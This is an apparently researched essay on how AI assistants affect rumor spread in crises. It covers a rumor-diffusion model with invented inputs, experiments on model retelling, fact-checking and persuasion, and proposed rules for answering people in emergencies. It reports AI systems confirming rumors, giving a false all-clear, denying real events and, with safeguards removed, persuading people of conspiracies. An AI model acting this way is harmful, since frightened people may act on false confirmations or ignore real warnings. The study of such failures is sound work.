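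In both models, spreaders contact people at random. Someone who hears the rumor for the first time becomes a spreader. If a spreader contacts someone who already knows the rumor, the spreader decides it is old news and stops. When two spreaders meet, both stop in Daley and Kendall's model, but only the one who made the contact stops in Maki and Thompson's. The rumor dies when no spreaders are left, usually before everyone has heard it.

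Later mathematicians loosened both rules. In *Limit theorems for a general stochastic rumour model* (2010), some people who hear the rumor never pass it on. In *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models* (2025), a spreader may keep spreading the rumor after meeting somebody who already knows it. Let *λ* be the share of new hearers who pass the rumor on, and *μ* the chance that a spreader stops after contacting somebody who knows it. In the original model, both equal 1.

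Now let *x* be the share of people who have not heard the rumor and *y* the share who are spreading it. Each contact reaches an ignorant with probability *x*, so the ignorants decline at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = −*xy*

A share *λ* of these new hearers become spreaders. Meanwhile each contact reaches somebody who already knows the rumor with probability 1 − *x*, and the spreader then stops with probability *μ*:

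d*y*/d*t* = *λxy* − *μ*(1 − *x*)*y*

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

d*y*/d*x* = *μ*/*x* − (*λ* + *μ*)

At the start almost everybody is an ignorant and hardly anyone is a spreader, so *x* = 1 and *y* is close to 0. Integrating from there gives

*y* = *μ* ln *x* + (*λ* + *μ*)(1 − *x*)

The rumor ends when *y* returns to 0. If *θ* is the share of people who have still not heard it by then, setting *y* = 0 and dividing by *μ* gives

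ln *θ* = −(1 + *λ*/*μ*)(1 − *θ*)

One solution is always *θ* = 1, meaning the rumor never took off. The other is the share of people who never hear a rumor that spreads, which is 20.3 percent when *λ* = *μ* = 1. Maki and Thompson got a different value, which Sudbury later corrected, according to *On quasi-stationary distributions for stochastic rumor models* (2025).

An assistant can change both inputs. Someone who asks about a rumor and then decides not to pass it on lowers *λ*. An assistant that confirms the rumor may lower *μ*, because a spreader who can add "Grok says it's true" has a reason to go on telling people who have already heard it. The inputs in this table are invented to show the size of the effects, and nobody has measured them:

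| Case | *λ* | *μ* | Never hear the rumor | Hear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 | 1 | 20.3% | 79.7% |
| Few consult it: 5% of new hearers ask, and all of them drop the rumor | 0.95 | 1 | 21.7% | 78.3% |
| Many consult it: 50% ask, and all of them drop the rumor | 0.5 | 1 | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| It confirms the rumor, so spreaders are half as likely to stop | 1 | 0.5 | 6.0% | 94.0% |

In a town of 1,000 people, 797 would hear the rumor without an assistant. If one new hearer in twenty asks an assistant and gets a perfectly persuasive answer, 783 would hear it, only 14 fewer. Public questions on X are much rarer than one in twenty. Users tagged Grok 353 times under the airport video, or about once for every 19,000 views. Some viewers probably asked an assistant in private or read somebody else's answer, but they would have to far outnumber those who tagged Grok for the total to reach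 5 percent.

If half of the new hearers ask, which would be heavy use, and all of them then drop the rumor, only 583 people hear it. If half ask but only half of those drop it, *λ* is 0.75 and about 713 people hear it. A note or an official alert that everyone sees could have the same effect without anybody asking, so the reach of a correction matters a great deal.

When the assistant confirms the rumor, only 60 people in the town never hear it, compared with 203 without the assistant. With *μ* at 0.5, a spreader stops after an average of two contacts with people who already know the rumor. *On the behaviour of a rumour process with random stifling* (2010) generalizes the model in a similar way, by letting the number of such contacts vary from person to person.

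The final result depends only on the ratio of *λ* to *μ*. If an assistant persuaded half of new hearers to drop a rumor, but made the remaining spreaders confident enough to be half as likely to stop, 20.3 percent of people would still never hear it. Grok's contradictory answers about the airport video could have had this effect, with the denials stopping some users and the confirmations encouraging others.

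The same equations show that an assistant limits a rumor much less if it arrives late. If it becomes available only after half of the town has heard the rumor, and half of all new hearers then ask it and drop the rumor, 25.5 percent of the town never hears the rumor. If the assistant is available from the start, that share is 41.7 percent. The delay removes more than three quarters of the benefit, because many people are already spreading the rumor by then and the assistant persuades only those who have just heard it.

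### What the model leaves out

The model counts the people who hear a rumor, regardless of whether they believe it or whether it is true. If the rumor is a correct warning that a dam is failing, and half of new hearers don't pass it on, 417 people in the model's town never get the warning. This is why an assistant that discourages sharing true reports as much as false ones is dangerous.

It also assumes that people who ask would otherwise have passed the rumor on. Many of them may have asked because they already doubted it, and people are less likely to repeat what they doubt. If so, counting the people who consult the assistant would overstate its effect on *λ*.

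In the model, a rumor also cannot revive once nobody is spreading it, but the theory that the US government had staged the Boston bombing returned after the police had caught the bombers. Stiflers in the model make no active attempt to stop others. *A process of rumor scotching on finite populations* (2014) adds such attempts and finds that stronger ones keep more people from ever hearing a rumor that spreads weakly, but help less against one that spreads easily. The 20.3 percent share is a result for large populations, and in a small group a rumor can die out early by chance.

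The least realistic assumption for social media is that the population is closed and mixes evenly, so that everyone is as likely to contact a stranger as a neighbor and each contact reaches one person. On X, a single account can reach hundreds of thousands of people at once. Most of the posts supporting the Lakemba rumor copied five tweets, mainly from television news services. Persuading the people running those accounts to wait would have limited the rumor far more than persuading one new hearer in twenty. An assistant's effect may therefore depend less on how many people consult it than on whether journalists and other widely followed users consult it before they post.

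## Experiments: how models retell claims and how people respond to AI answers

The calculations about a town of 1,000 people used invented figures for how often an AI answer makes somebody drop a rumor. Researchers can measure some of these figures in experiments by choosing who sees an AI answer and comparing those people with others who don't. They can also test a model on its own by giving it a text and checking what is left after one retelling or a hundred.

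### Models playing the telephone game

Researchers now test language models with Allport and Postman's method, in which each reteller passes a report to the next. In 2023 Acerbi and Stubbersfield had models summarize stories that earlier experimenters had given to people. Those people had passed on negative information more readily than positive, social information more readily than other kinds, and details that fit a stereotype more readily than details that did not. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reports that the models showed many of the same biases. So something like assimilation can happen in a machine that has no stake in the story, presumably because it learned from human writing.

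Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) argue in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that a bias too small to notice in one output can grow along a chain of outputs. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models translated texts back and forth, and adding languages or models to the chain often increased the distortion. Someone who asks in Hindi about an event reported in English relies on at least one translation.

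*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) allows the closest comparison with human rumor. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They passed its message to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, repeating this for 100 retellings. They ran the whole chain 100 times.

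On average, about nine of the article's 26 marked details survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings. The name of the city always survived. Quotations and percentages usually disappeared within a few retellings, and half of the hedges disappeared after one. By the end, the article had shrunk to about 50 words.

This is levelling, and as with people, the steepest loss came at the start. But the model took about 20 retellings to lose two thirds of the details, while Allport and Postman's participants lost about 70 percent in five or six. The model had the previous message in its input each time, so it did not have to remember anything.

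The model made tentative claims more confident and certain claims less so, whereas people sharpen what they retell. In another of their experiments, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the versions started between 2.4 and 7.2, and after 100 retellings they had all settled near 4.4. During a crisis, this could do harm by making a witness's guess sound firmer than it was and an evacuation order sound more like advice.

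The model also changed the emotion of a text more often when the audience was human. Ghafouri and Ferrara started with a social media post by someone anxious about changing jobs. After 100 retellings between AI agents, 96 percent of the texts still sounded anxious. When they then told the model to share the text with a human reader, only 27 percent sounded anxious and 55 percent had become hopeful. A frightened eyewitness account of a fire might also reach readers in a more hopeful form, but worry about a new job is weak evidence for how the model would retell that kind of fear.

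These experiments used one model and a handful of texts, and telling the model to share "the important parts" was close to telling it to shorten the message. Nobody gets news that has been retold 100 times, but two or three retellings are quite possible, for example when an AI-written Community Note condenses an article and Grok then condenses the note. Even that few could matter, because hedges were among the first things the model dropped.

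### Do summaries claim more than their sources?

A more realistic test is to have a model summarize a document once. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) did this in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collecting 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They looked for three ways a summary can go further than its source: dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a result about patients in general; changing a finding from the past tense to the present; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

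All three could easily happen to crisis news. For example, "the bridge was open at noon" could become "the bridge is open", and a report that police searched a station could become advice to avoid it.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained such a broad conclusion. When ChatGPT-4o summarized them, 65 of its summaries did. When the researchers told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The same instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count from 31 to 24, so asking for accuracy may help or hurt depending on the model. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who had summarized 100 medical articles for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries. The experts had to be brief too, so brevity alone does not explain the difference.

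This only indirectly supports the prediction that assistants drop hedges. Peters and Chin-Yee measured the scope of conclusions and did not count words such as "unconfirmed", and they ran their latest tests in March 2025. In the BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues, lost qualifiers caused very few of the errors. A direct test would give current models breaking news reports and count how many of the hedges in them appear in the answers.

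Unfortunately, readers seem to like the retold texts. Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each text and had some read the original and others the version retold through the chain. People who read the retold library article answered 42 percent of factual questions correctly, compared with 81 percent for those who read the original. But people found the retold version of the tentative sweetener text more credible than the original (4.4 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale) and were more willing to share it (4.2 against 3.2).

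### Right, wrong and unsure verdicts

The best-known experiment on AI fact-checks found that they did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people saw only the headlines, some also saw verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5, and some also saw fact-checks written by people. The researchers measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed minus the percentage of false ones. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, while ChatGPT's verdicts lowered it by 4.5 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

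ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, called four false and gave uncertain answers on 13. It had no web search, and it typically answered that a claim was possible but that it had no information about it.

Current assistants can search the web, and *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested what difference that makes. Its 705 American participants rated their trust in eight recent political headlines from 1 to 5, before and after discussing each one with a web-searching chatbot based on GPT-5.1. In the first study, everyone used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning bot, and in the second, participants chose one. The bots correctly judged 80 to 91 percent of the headlines.

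| Headline and verdict | Belief, DeVerna and colleagues | Willingness to share, DeVerna and colleagues | Trust (1 to 5), He and colleagues, first and second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | No significant change | +11 points | +0.93, +1.09 |
| True, called false | −13 points | No significant change | −0.96, −1.02 |
| True, left open | No significant change | No significant change | −0.63, +0.19 |
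| False, called false | No significant change | No significant change | −0.78, −0.85 |
| False, called true | Did not occur | Did not occur | +0.45, +0.27 |
| False, left open | +9 points | +10 points | −0.49, −0.66 |

People followed the newer bots much more than they followed ChatGPT 3.5, probably because the newer bots gave reasons and linked to sources. They also followed them when the bots were wrong. A mistaken denial of a true headline lowered trust about as much as a correct confirmation raised it. If those averages held in a crisis, each true report an assistant wrongly denied would cancel the benefit of about one it correctly confirmed. This is the main reason blanket denial is dangerous, and it applies even if users never find out about the mistakes.

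The large gains from confirming true headlines also matter, though most research on corrections measures only whether people stop believing false things. In an emergency, someone who doubts a real evacuation order may be in more danger than someone who believes a false one. An assistant could help the person who doubts a real order by confirming that the county issued it.

The results are harder to interpret when the AI doesn't say whether a claim is true or false. ChatGPT's uncertainty made people more likely to believe false headlines, while "unverifiable" from the newer bots made people trust claims less. The first result comes from only two headlines. The wording may also explain the difference, since "it is possible that" suggests a claim could be true, while "unverifiable" casts doubt on it. Both phrases changed people's opinions, so an assistant can still influence people when it says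 it doesn't know.

DeVerna and colleagues compared people who saw verdicts with people who did not, whereas He and colleagues compared each person's ratings before and after a chat. Part of the change in the second experiment could therefore come from people giving the answers they thought the researchers expected. That is unlikely to account for a whole point on a five-point scale, but it may make the newer bots look more effective than they are.

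Without an assistant, people would often search the web. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) randomly assigned people to research political topics with a chatbot or a search engine, and the two worked equally well. The topics, such as immigration and climate change, had years of published evidence behind them.

### Does it matter which assistant answers?

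Renault and colleagues supplemented their records of requests on X with an experiment on 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from Grok or Perplexity made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers revealed which model had written the answer, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok but not to Perplexity.

A source's label does not always affect how persuasive it is. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes an experiment in which 955 people discussed a dubious belief with an AI. Some thought they were talking to a human expert, but this made no difference to how much they changed their minds. This result is compatible with the finding about Grok, because Grok is closely associated with its owner, Elon Musk, while "AI" and "expert" carry little partisan meaning in the United States.

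In the experiments by He and colleagues, people could see which outlets each bot relied on, such as Breitbart or The Guardian. Given the choice, 89 percent of liberals took the left-leaning bot and 64 percent of conservatives took the right-leaning one. A bot from the other side was just as good at lowering trust in false headlines as one from their own side, but somewhat worse at raising trust in true headlines that favored the other party.

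This supports only part of the prediction about distrust. People avoid sources from the other side when they can choose, but most still shift their views when they hear what such a source says. However, all the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot for money. The people the prediction is mainly about would not have signed up, or would have left the chat.

### Arguing about events a few days old

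Since 2024, the strongest evidence that an AI can change minds has come from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 believers each discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which was told to argue against it. Belief fell by about 20 percent and was still lower two months later. A follow-up with 1,297 people, *Just the facts*, varied the conversations in eight ways, and most of the changes left the effect intact.

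Those theories were mostly old, and the model's training data included years of rebuttals, which don't yet exist for a rumor about yesterday's shooting. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) therefore ran the experiment 3 to 11 days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and again 6 to 8 days after the murder of Charlie Kirk. Their analysis included 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 with such views about the second.

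Each participant described a theory and rated it from 0 to 100. Half then discussed it with one of Google's Gemini models, which tried to talk them out of it. A quarter read a list of 15 checked facts with sources. The rest debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Compared with the debate about pets, the conversation lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after Kirk's death. Conspiracy belief had averaged about 64 in both samples, so most people became somewhat less sure, but few changed sides. Compared with the list of facts, the reductions were 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the list lowered belief only slightly more than the pet debate did.

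This result fits poorly with the prediction that an answer works only if it adds something checkable from a trusted source. The list contained many checkable facts from outlets ranging from CNN to Fox News, but it barely changed anyone's beliefs. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often pointed out how much was unknown, asked people what would change their minds and recommended reliable sources. This worked about as well as the more factual conversations about Kirk. Checkable facts may matter less than addressing a person's particular reason for believing the story. But the chatbot's advantage over plain text may not be general, because written refutations have worked about as well as chatbots against election rumors.

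The conversation about Trump's shooting did not increase trust in the official explanation. Costello and colleagues suggest this was because there was hardly an official explanation to trust. People can apparently partly give up a rumor without accepting another explanation, which is reasonable when investigators have not found a motive.

Longer-lasting effects are doubtful. Two months after the first study, people who had had the debunking conversation were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. After the Kirk study, the conversation had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan (a half-point difference on the 100-point scale).

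Even in a study meant to correct false beliefs, the model generated false statements in 34 conversations that Kirk had not been murdered. The researchers kept these conversations in their main analysis, and leaving them out did not change the immediate results.

Language models can also persuade people of false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. Ordinary assistants are not designed to promote rumors, but the result gives no reason to expect people to resist a mistaken answer just because it is mistaken.

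### Hedges, confidence labels and sources

Whether people believe a hedged answer less depends on how it is hedged. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 Americans a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some versions signaled high or low confidence with a label or wording, some listed sources, and some did neither.

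Signs of low confidence reduced the perceived accuracy of the answer from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. That is a small drop for a warning that the answer may be wrong, and it is about as large as the difference in ratings between correct and incorrect answers. Listing sources also made little difference. In interviews, some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate.

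The hedges in that experiment were vague, such as a remark that not all sources agreed. They also appeared as often on correct answers as on incorrect ones, so people lost nothing by ignoring them. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested more targeted hedges in a task people did with an AI. When the researchers placed hedges only on the AI's mistakes, people accepted 34 percent of those mistakes instead of 59 percent, and their acceptance of correct answers hardly changed.

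When the AI chose where to hedge, it hedged 29 mistakes and 13 correct answers. Hedging reduced acceptance of the mistakes by 16 points, which was not statistically significant, and cut acceptance of the correct answers from 87 to 49 percent. An assistant that labels everything "unconfirmed" during an emergency could likewise make people less likely to accept a genuine warning.

Citing sources has a similar weakness. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when the cited page gives the claim little support. People also often do not open the link. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users, 95 percent said they checked answers sometimes but not always, and only 14 people said they always did.

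People may respond more strongly once they learn the truth. When Warren and colleagues revealed that a chatbot's answer had been wrong, trust in the chatbot fell by an average of 1.4 points out of five. It fell further among people who had seen a sign of high confidence than among those who had seen a sign of low confidence. This fits the prediction that a confident denial damages trust when events contradict it. The experiment differs from a crisis, where no one announces the correct answer a minute later.

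### AI-written notes before a crowd of raters

In all these experiments, one person reads one answer. Community Notes, by contrast, shows an AI's text to thousands of raters, who can reject it before other users see it. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They compared these with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

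Raters preferred the AI's notes to human notes. On a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 0.10 higher, and left-leaning raters gave them nearly the same advantage. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Raters also marked the AI's notes as less opinionated and better sourced.

Yet X displayed only 13 percent of the AI's notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. The AI's notes usually came later, because X lets AI writers work on a post only after enough users have flagged it. When a post had both kinds of note, the human one came first two thirds of the time and had longer to collect ratings. Li and Bakker tried to correct for this by counting only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post. On those ratings, the AI's notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness, and the difference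 in how many AI and human notes X would have displayed was too small to be reliable.

The AI wrote clearly better notes than people did on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources exist, but little or no better ones on AI-generated content. This difference matters for crisis rumors because fake footage is one of the main problems in a war.

These ratings measure whether people found a note helpful, not whether it was accurate or changed anyone's mind. But the raters were ordinary X users reacting to real posts, unlike the participants in the paid experiments. The raters also disagreed with each other politically, so their ratings are some evidence that an AI can write corrections that both sides accept.

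### Changing beliefs without changing what people share

DeVerna and colleagues asked one group whether they believed headlines and another whether they would share them, because thinking about accuracy can itself change what someone is willing to share. Human fact-checks improved discernment in belief by 18 points but in sharing by only 9. When ChatGPT correctly confirmed a true headline, people were more willing to share it, but the number who believed it did not change significantly. When it correctly judged a headline false, neither belief nor willingness to share changed.

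Another part of that experiment let people choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict. Those who looked were 29 to 39 percentage points more willing to share the headline, whatever the verdict was. The verdicts probably did not cause most of this difference, because people who are thinking of sharing something have more reason to check it. If the same is true in a crisis, an assistant's users include many people who are about to pass on a rumor, so its answers matter more than you would expect from the number of users.

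Fear also affects sharing separately from accuracy. *Who Is Spreading AI-Generated Health Rumors?* (Xie, 2025) found that people were more willing to share frightening health rumors from an AI than hopeful ones. They were also more willing to share after using the AI to learn something than after using it for company. In Walker and Beckerle's earlier experiment, students repeated frightening and hopeful rumors equally readily, but there were only 24 of them.

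Some evidence suggests that a good conversation makes people push back against rumors. After the dialogues in the 2024 study of conspiracy theories, participants said they were more likely to unfollow people who promote such theories and more willing to argue with them, according to MIT Sloan. That would help, because corrections made in private chats are otherwise hidden from public view. But participants only reported what they would do. None of these experiments tracked what participants posted on a real platform, so the share of new hearers who pass a rumor on after asking an assistant, *λ* in the rumor model, is still unmeasured.

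### Calm participants and frightened people

The people in these experiments were at home, in no danger, and paid for their attention, whereas someone deciding whether to leave a building will read a sentence or two. Warren and colleagues made participants look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds. The conversations about Trump and Kirk averaged seven minutes and took at least five rounds. Even under these conditions, 32 people quit the debunking conversation in the Trump study, while three quit the debate about pets, which had about half as many participants.

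That suggests the experiments overstate how much a long, careful answer can do in an emergency, and they may understate the effect of a short one. If Shibutani was right that intense excitement makes people less critical, a flat "yes" or "no" could sway a frightened person more than it sways a survey participant. But participants in the screenshot experiment were slightly more skeptical about the drug than about the houseplant, so higher stakes can also make people more careful. Pezzo and Beckstead found that belief strongly affected whether people passed on rumors during real emergencies, and that the effect was strongest for the most frightening rumors. So the link between belief and sharing may be stronger in a crisis than in the laboratory.

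People with experience in a subject can still follow wrong AI advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested community health workers in India on cases where the right answer was unclear or disputed. The workers followed the chatbot's advice about 74 percent of the time and were only modestly more likely to follow it when it was correct. They were better at resisting its mistakes when it spoke like the health department, apparently because the formal tone reminded them of their training and made them think.

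Laboratory experiments can put people under some pressure. *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026) describes a game in which 1,240 people had 75 seconds to decide whether to "evacuate" before a disaster that might not come. Leaving cost a dollar, and anyone who stayed when the disaster struck lost all the money they had been given. Some players knew whether it would strike and could send messages to their neighbors. The game had no chatbot, but adding one that is sometimes wrong would come closer to a real crisis than testing people on another set of political headlines.

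The closest experiments so far are two simulated floods by the communication researcher Shupei Yuan, which Bruns (2025) reports in *How Does Chatbot Use Affect Perceptions of Crisis Situations?*. In the first, 433 people used a copy of the US government's flood advice page, either as plain text, with a comment box or with a chatbot. People who had the chatbot thought the process was fairer but the outcomes were less fair. They also felt less at risk and were less willing to evacuate. The chatbot had a limited range and may have only repeated what was on the page. The second study, in which 190 people used a different chatbot, found no statistically significant effects, but a sample that small could easily miss a modest effect. Participants in both studies knew the flood wasn't real.

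## How an assistant should answer during a crisis

Nobody has yet compared different ways of answering people in a real emergency. Rules for AI assistants therefore have to rest on telephone logs, old tweets, case reports and experiments with people who were in no danger. That evidence strongly supports some rules, while others depend on which mistakes do the most harm.

### What a good answer contains

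An answer should separate what somebody has confirmed, what people are reporting and what nobody knows yet, and it should give times and name sources. WestJet's denial gave people something to check, whereas most of Grok's answers to verification requests did not. Listing sources made little difference to readers in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, but a source can still help people other than the one who asked. If a user forwards an answer citing the fire department to a neighborhood chat, one member can call the department and correct the answer for everybody. Times help because information goes out of date. "The bridge is open" can become false within minutes, while "the county listed the bridge as open at 2:15 p.m." stays true and lets readers see how old the information is.

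All this makes the answer longer, and someone hiding in a stockroom may read only the first sentence. That sentence should contain whatever affects the reader's safety.

An assistant should also count independent sources instead of posts, since copies of five tweets made up most of the support for the Lakemba rumor. Suppose the odds that an attack involves a second gunman are 1 to 9, or 10 percent, and that a witness is three times as likely to report one if there is one as if there isn't. Each independent report multiplies the odds by three. Four independent reports raise the odds to 81 to 9, or 90 percent, but one report and three copies of it raise them only to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Four people who heard the same echo in a parking garage aren't fully independent either, even if none of them copied the others.

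An assistant often can't tell which posts were copied from others. It can count posts with the same wording or picture as one source, although it will then sometimes count too few sources. With an accusation, this only delays confirmation, but delaying a warning could lead to deaths, so the assistant should pass on a credible warning at once and label it unconfirmed.

An assistant should check the question itself, because assistants often missed the false details that Suzgun and colleagues planted. Assistants can also be too skeptical. Perplexity rejected the true premise that American forces had captured Nicolás Maduro. An assistant should search before it objects, then say which part of the question is confirmed: "Police have confirmed a shooting but have not said how many people fired."

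An assistant should not name a suspect before officials or solid news reports do. The false accusations against Sunil Tripathi and Michael Mallinson show why. A report should count as solid only if the outlet explains how it knows, because some news organizations repeated the claim about Tripathi. The decision is harder when a gunman is still at large, because people may want to be able to recognize him. But police can publish a name or picture themselves if they need the public's help. Until they do, people are safer knowing which streets to avoid than hearing a name that may be wrong. Even after officials name someone, the assistant should describe his status exactly as they do, because a man whom police want to question may turn out to be a witness.

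An assistant also shouldn't deny an event because its training data doesn't mention it, as ChatGPT did with Maduro's capture. Some skepticism is reasonable, because presidents are rarely captured and hoaxes are common. But the assistant still has to search, and if it finds nothing, it should say only that. How much an empty search means depends on the event and how much time has passed. It means almost nothing ten minutes after a shooting, but two days after a president's supposed capture, it is close to proof that the capture didn't happen.

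When the evidence is good, the assistant should confirm a true claim plainly, for example by saying "Yes, the county has ordered your area to evacuate." Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 experimental articles, which found that people were worse at recognizing true news than false news. They also cite a study in which common measures against misinformation made factual information seem less credible. Experiments by He and colleagues showed that correct confirmations can counter this. But people may think a confirmation covers more than the evidence does, so the assistant must say exactly what it is confirming. After the attack on the tower in Riyadh, for example, answering only "confirmed" would have supported a fake video of the real event.

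An assistant should never give an all-clear that the warning authority has not given. If wrongly sending someone back to the coast does 1,000 times as much harm as keeping a safe person away for another hour, an all-clear does more good than harm only when the chance that the danger remains is below about 0.1 percent. An assistant that relies on web pages can rarely be that sure, as Grok's false all-clear for Hawaii showed.

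Authorities can be slow to lift a warning, and people may spend hours in a locked room after the danger has passed. The assistant can tell them what has changed, such as an arrest, while making clear that the order still stands. It also shouldn't tell people to stay put whatever happens, because someone whose hiding place is filling with smoke has to leave.

In every early answer, the assistant should say when to ask again. The agency that ran Chicago's line reported that most callers were satisfied to hear that somebody was checking. If police have announced a briefing for 4 p.m., the assistant can give that time. Otherwise, it can name the event that would change its answer. It must not say "I'm looking into it" if it won't keep checking after it replies.

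### Does "unconfirmed" calm people or send them elsewhere?

If Jamuna Prasad was right that people try to fill the gap an unexplained event leaves, someone who hears "nobody has confirmed that" may turn to a neighbor, a stranger on X or another assistant for a firmer answer. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep their assistants from saying that a claim is unconfirmed. OpenAI promoted a March 2026 update in its *Model Release Notes* partly because it reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". A user in a hurry may see "unconfirmed" as both a caveat and a dead end.

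Uncertain answers can also backfire. When ChatGPT 3.5 gave uncertain answers about two false headlines, people became more likely to believe them. *Rumors on the agenda* (Fine, Nord and colleagues, 2025), a handbook on crisis communication, advises organizations to avoid information vacuums, and an assistant that answers only "unconfirmed" leaves one.

But other evidence suggests that people can accept not knowing. The chatbot that discussed the 2024 Trump shooting lowered conspiracy beliefs while telling participants how little anyone knew, and the newer bots that He and colleagues tested lowered trust in false headlines that the bots had not judged true or false. Neither finding is conclusive, because nobody recorded what the participants looked up afterwards.

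These results conflict less than they seem to, because the answers were so different. ChatGPT 3.5 only expressed uncertainty, whereas a Chicago operator could also give confirmed facts and promise to call back. People who got ChatGPT's answer had no reason to stop looking and didn't know where to look. So the word "unconfirmed" probably matters less than what comes with it. If an assistant adds the known facts and a link to the county's warning page, and the user goes there, it was right to send her elsewhere.

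Fine and colleagues also recommend "watchful waiting" for managing rumors. That can suit an agency that doesn't want to draw attention to a rumor about to die out. An assistant can't wait, because the person asking has already heard the rumor.

An assistant should give people an accurate picture and help them act sensibly rather than try to calm them. Fine and colleagues point out that moderate anxiety can make people more aware, and someone inside a mall during a shooting ought to be alarmed.

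An assistant should also attach each hedge, such as "unconfirmed", to a particular claim and drop it once somebody with direct knowledge has settled that claim. In one of the experiments on hedging, hedges on correct answers made people much less willing to accept those answers.

Researchers could test much of this during an emergency drill. They could tell some participants only that a claim is "unconfirmed", give others the same verdict with the known facts and the time of the next update, and give the rest a confident guess. They would then record what participants opened next and whether they followed the drill's instructions. If participants who got the fuller answer turned to strangers' posts as often as those who got only the verdict, Prasad's view would look right, and developers would need a different approach.

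### How far to trust officials

Most of these rules rely on officials, whose record in crises is mixed. An assistant that only repeated what officials said would have spread unsubstantiated reports of killings after Hurricane Katrina, failed to warn of the tsunami in Chile, and helped New York's mayor, John Lindsay, cover up violence.

Ignoring officials would be worse. In Wetteren, where the authorities published nothing about the toxic gas, people online produced an alarmist account of their own. For some facts there is also no other source, since only the warning center can say whether its warning is still in force. An assistant should therefore decide how far to trust officials according to what they are talking about:

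| What officials say | Invented example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| An order or warning of their own | "The evacuation order for Zone 3 is still in force" | State it as a fact, with the time |
| Something their staff did or saw | "Officers have arrested one man" | Attribute it, and add any independent evidence |
| An early count or cause | "A gas leak caused the explosion" | Attribute it, give the time and say that it may change |
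| A defense of their own conduct | "Our officers fired only after he did" | Attribute it, and look for footage, witnesses or court records |
| Reassurance that conflicts with firsthand reports | "There is no flooding", while residents post pictures of water in the streets | Report both, and advise caution |
| Nothing, or "no comment" | Police will not discuss a second gunman | Say that they have not commented, and never treat this as a denial |

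If an assistant advises caution when residents contradict officials, a hoaxer could post a false warning about a dam, and people might flee as they did in Port Jervis. The advice should therefore depend on how much effort and risk the precaution involves. Walking to higher ground takes little effort and could save a life. Driving out of town with thousands of others can cause accidents and block the roads for ambulances, so an assistant should have much stronger evidence before advising it.

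Critics might also say that an assistant that questions officials encourages people who see cover-ups everywhere. To avoid this, the assistant should base its doubts on specific evidence, such as footage or a conflicting statement from another agency, and never on a general belief that governments lie. If it has told users "police say this, and no reporter has been able to check it", some distrustful users may be more likely to believe it when it later says that reporters have checked, though no experiment has tested this.

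Lindsay's lie is the hardest case because it may have prevented violence. An assistant still shouldn't repeat such a lie. Residents who could see the violence would stop trusting the assistant, and a popular one could lose trust in many cities at once.

Where the government controls the press, independent sources are harder to count. Five newspapers may all print the same statement from a ministry, which makes them one source. The assistant should then say that it has found only official accounts and look for residents' footage or foreign reporting.

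### "Is there a second shooter at the mall?"

Suppose somebody starts shooting at a mall at 2 p.m. on a Saturday, and people ask an assistant, "Is there a second shooter at the mall?" Everything in this example is invented.

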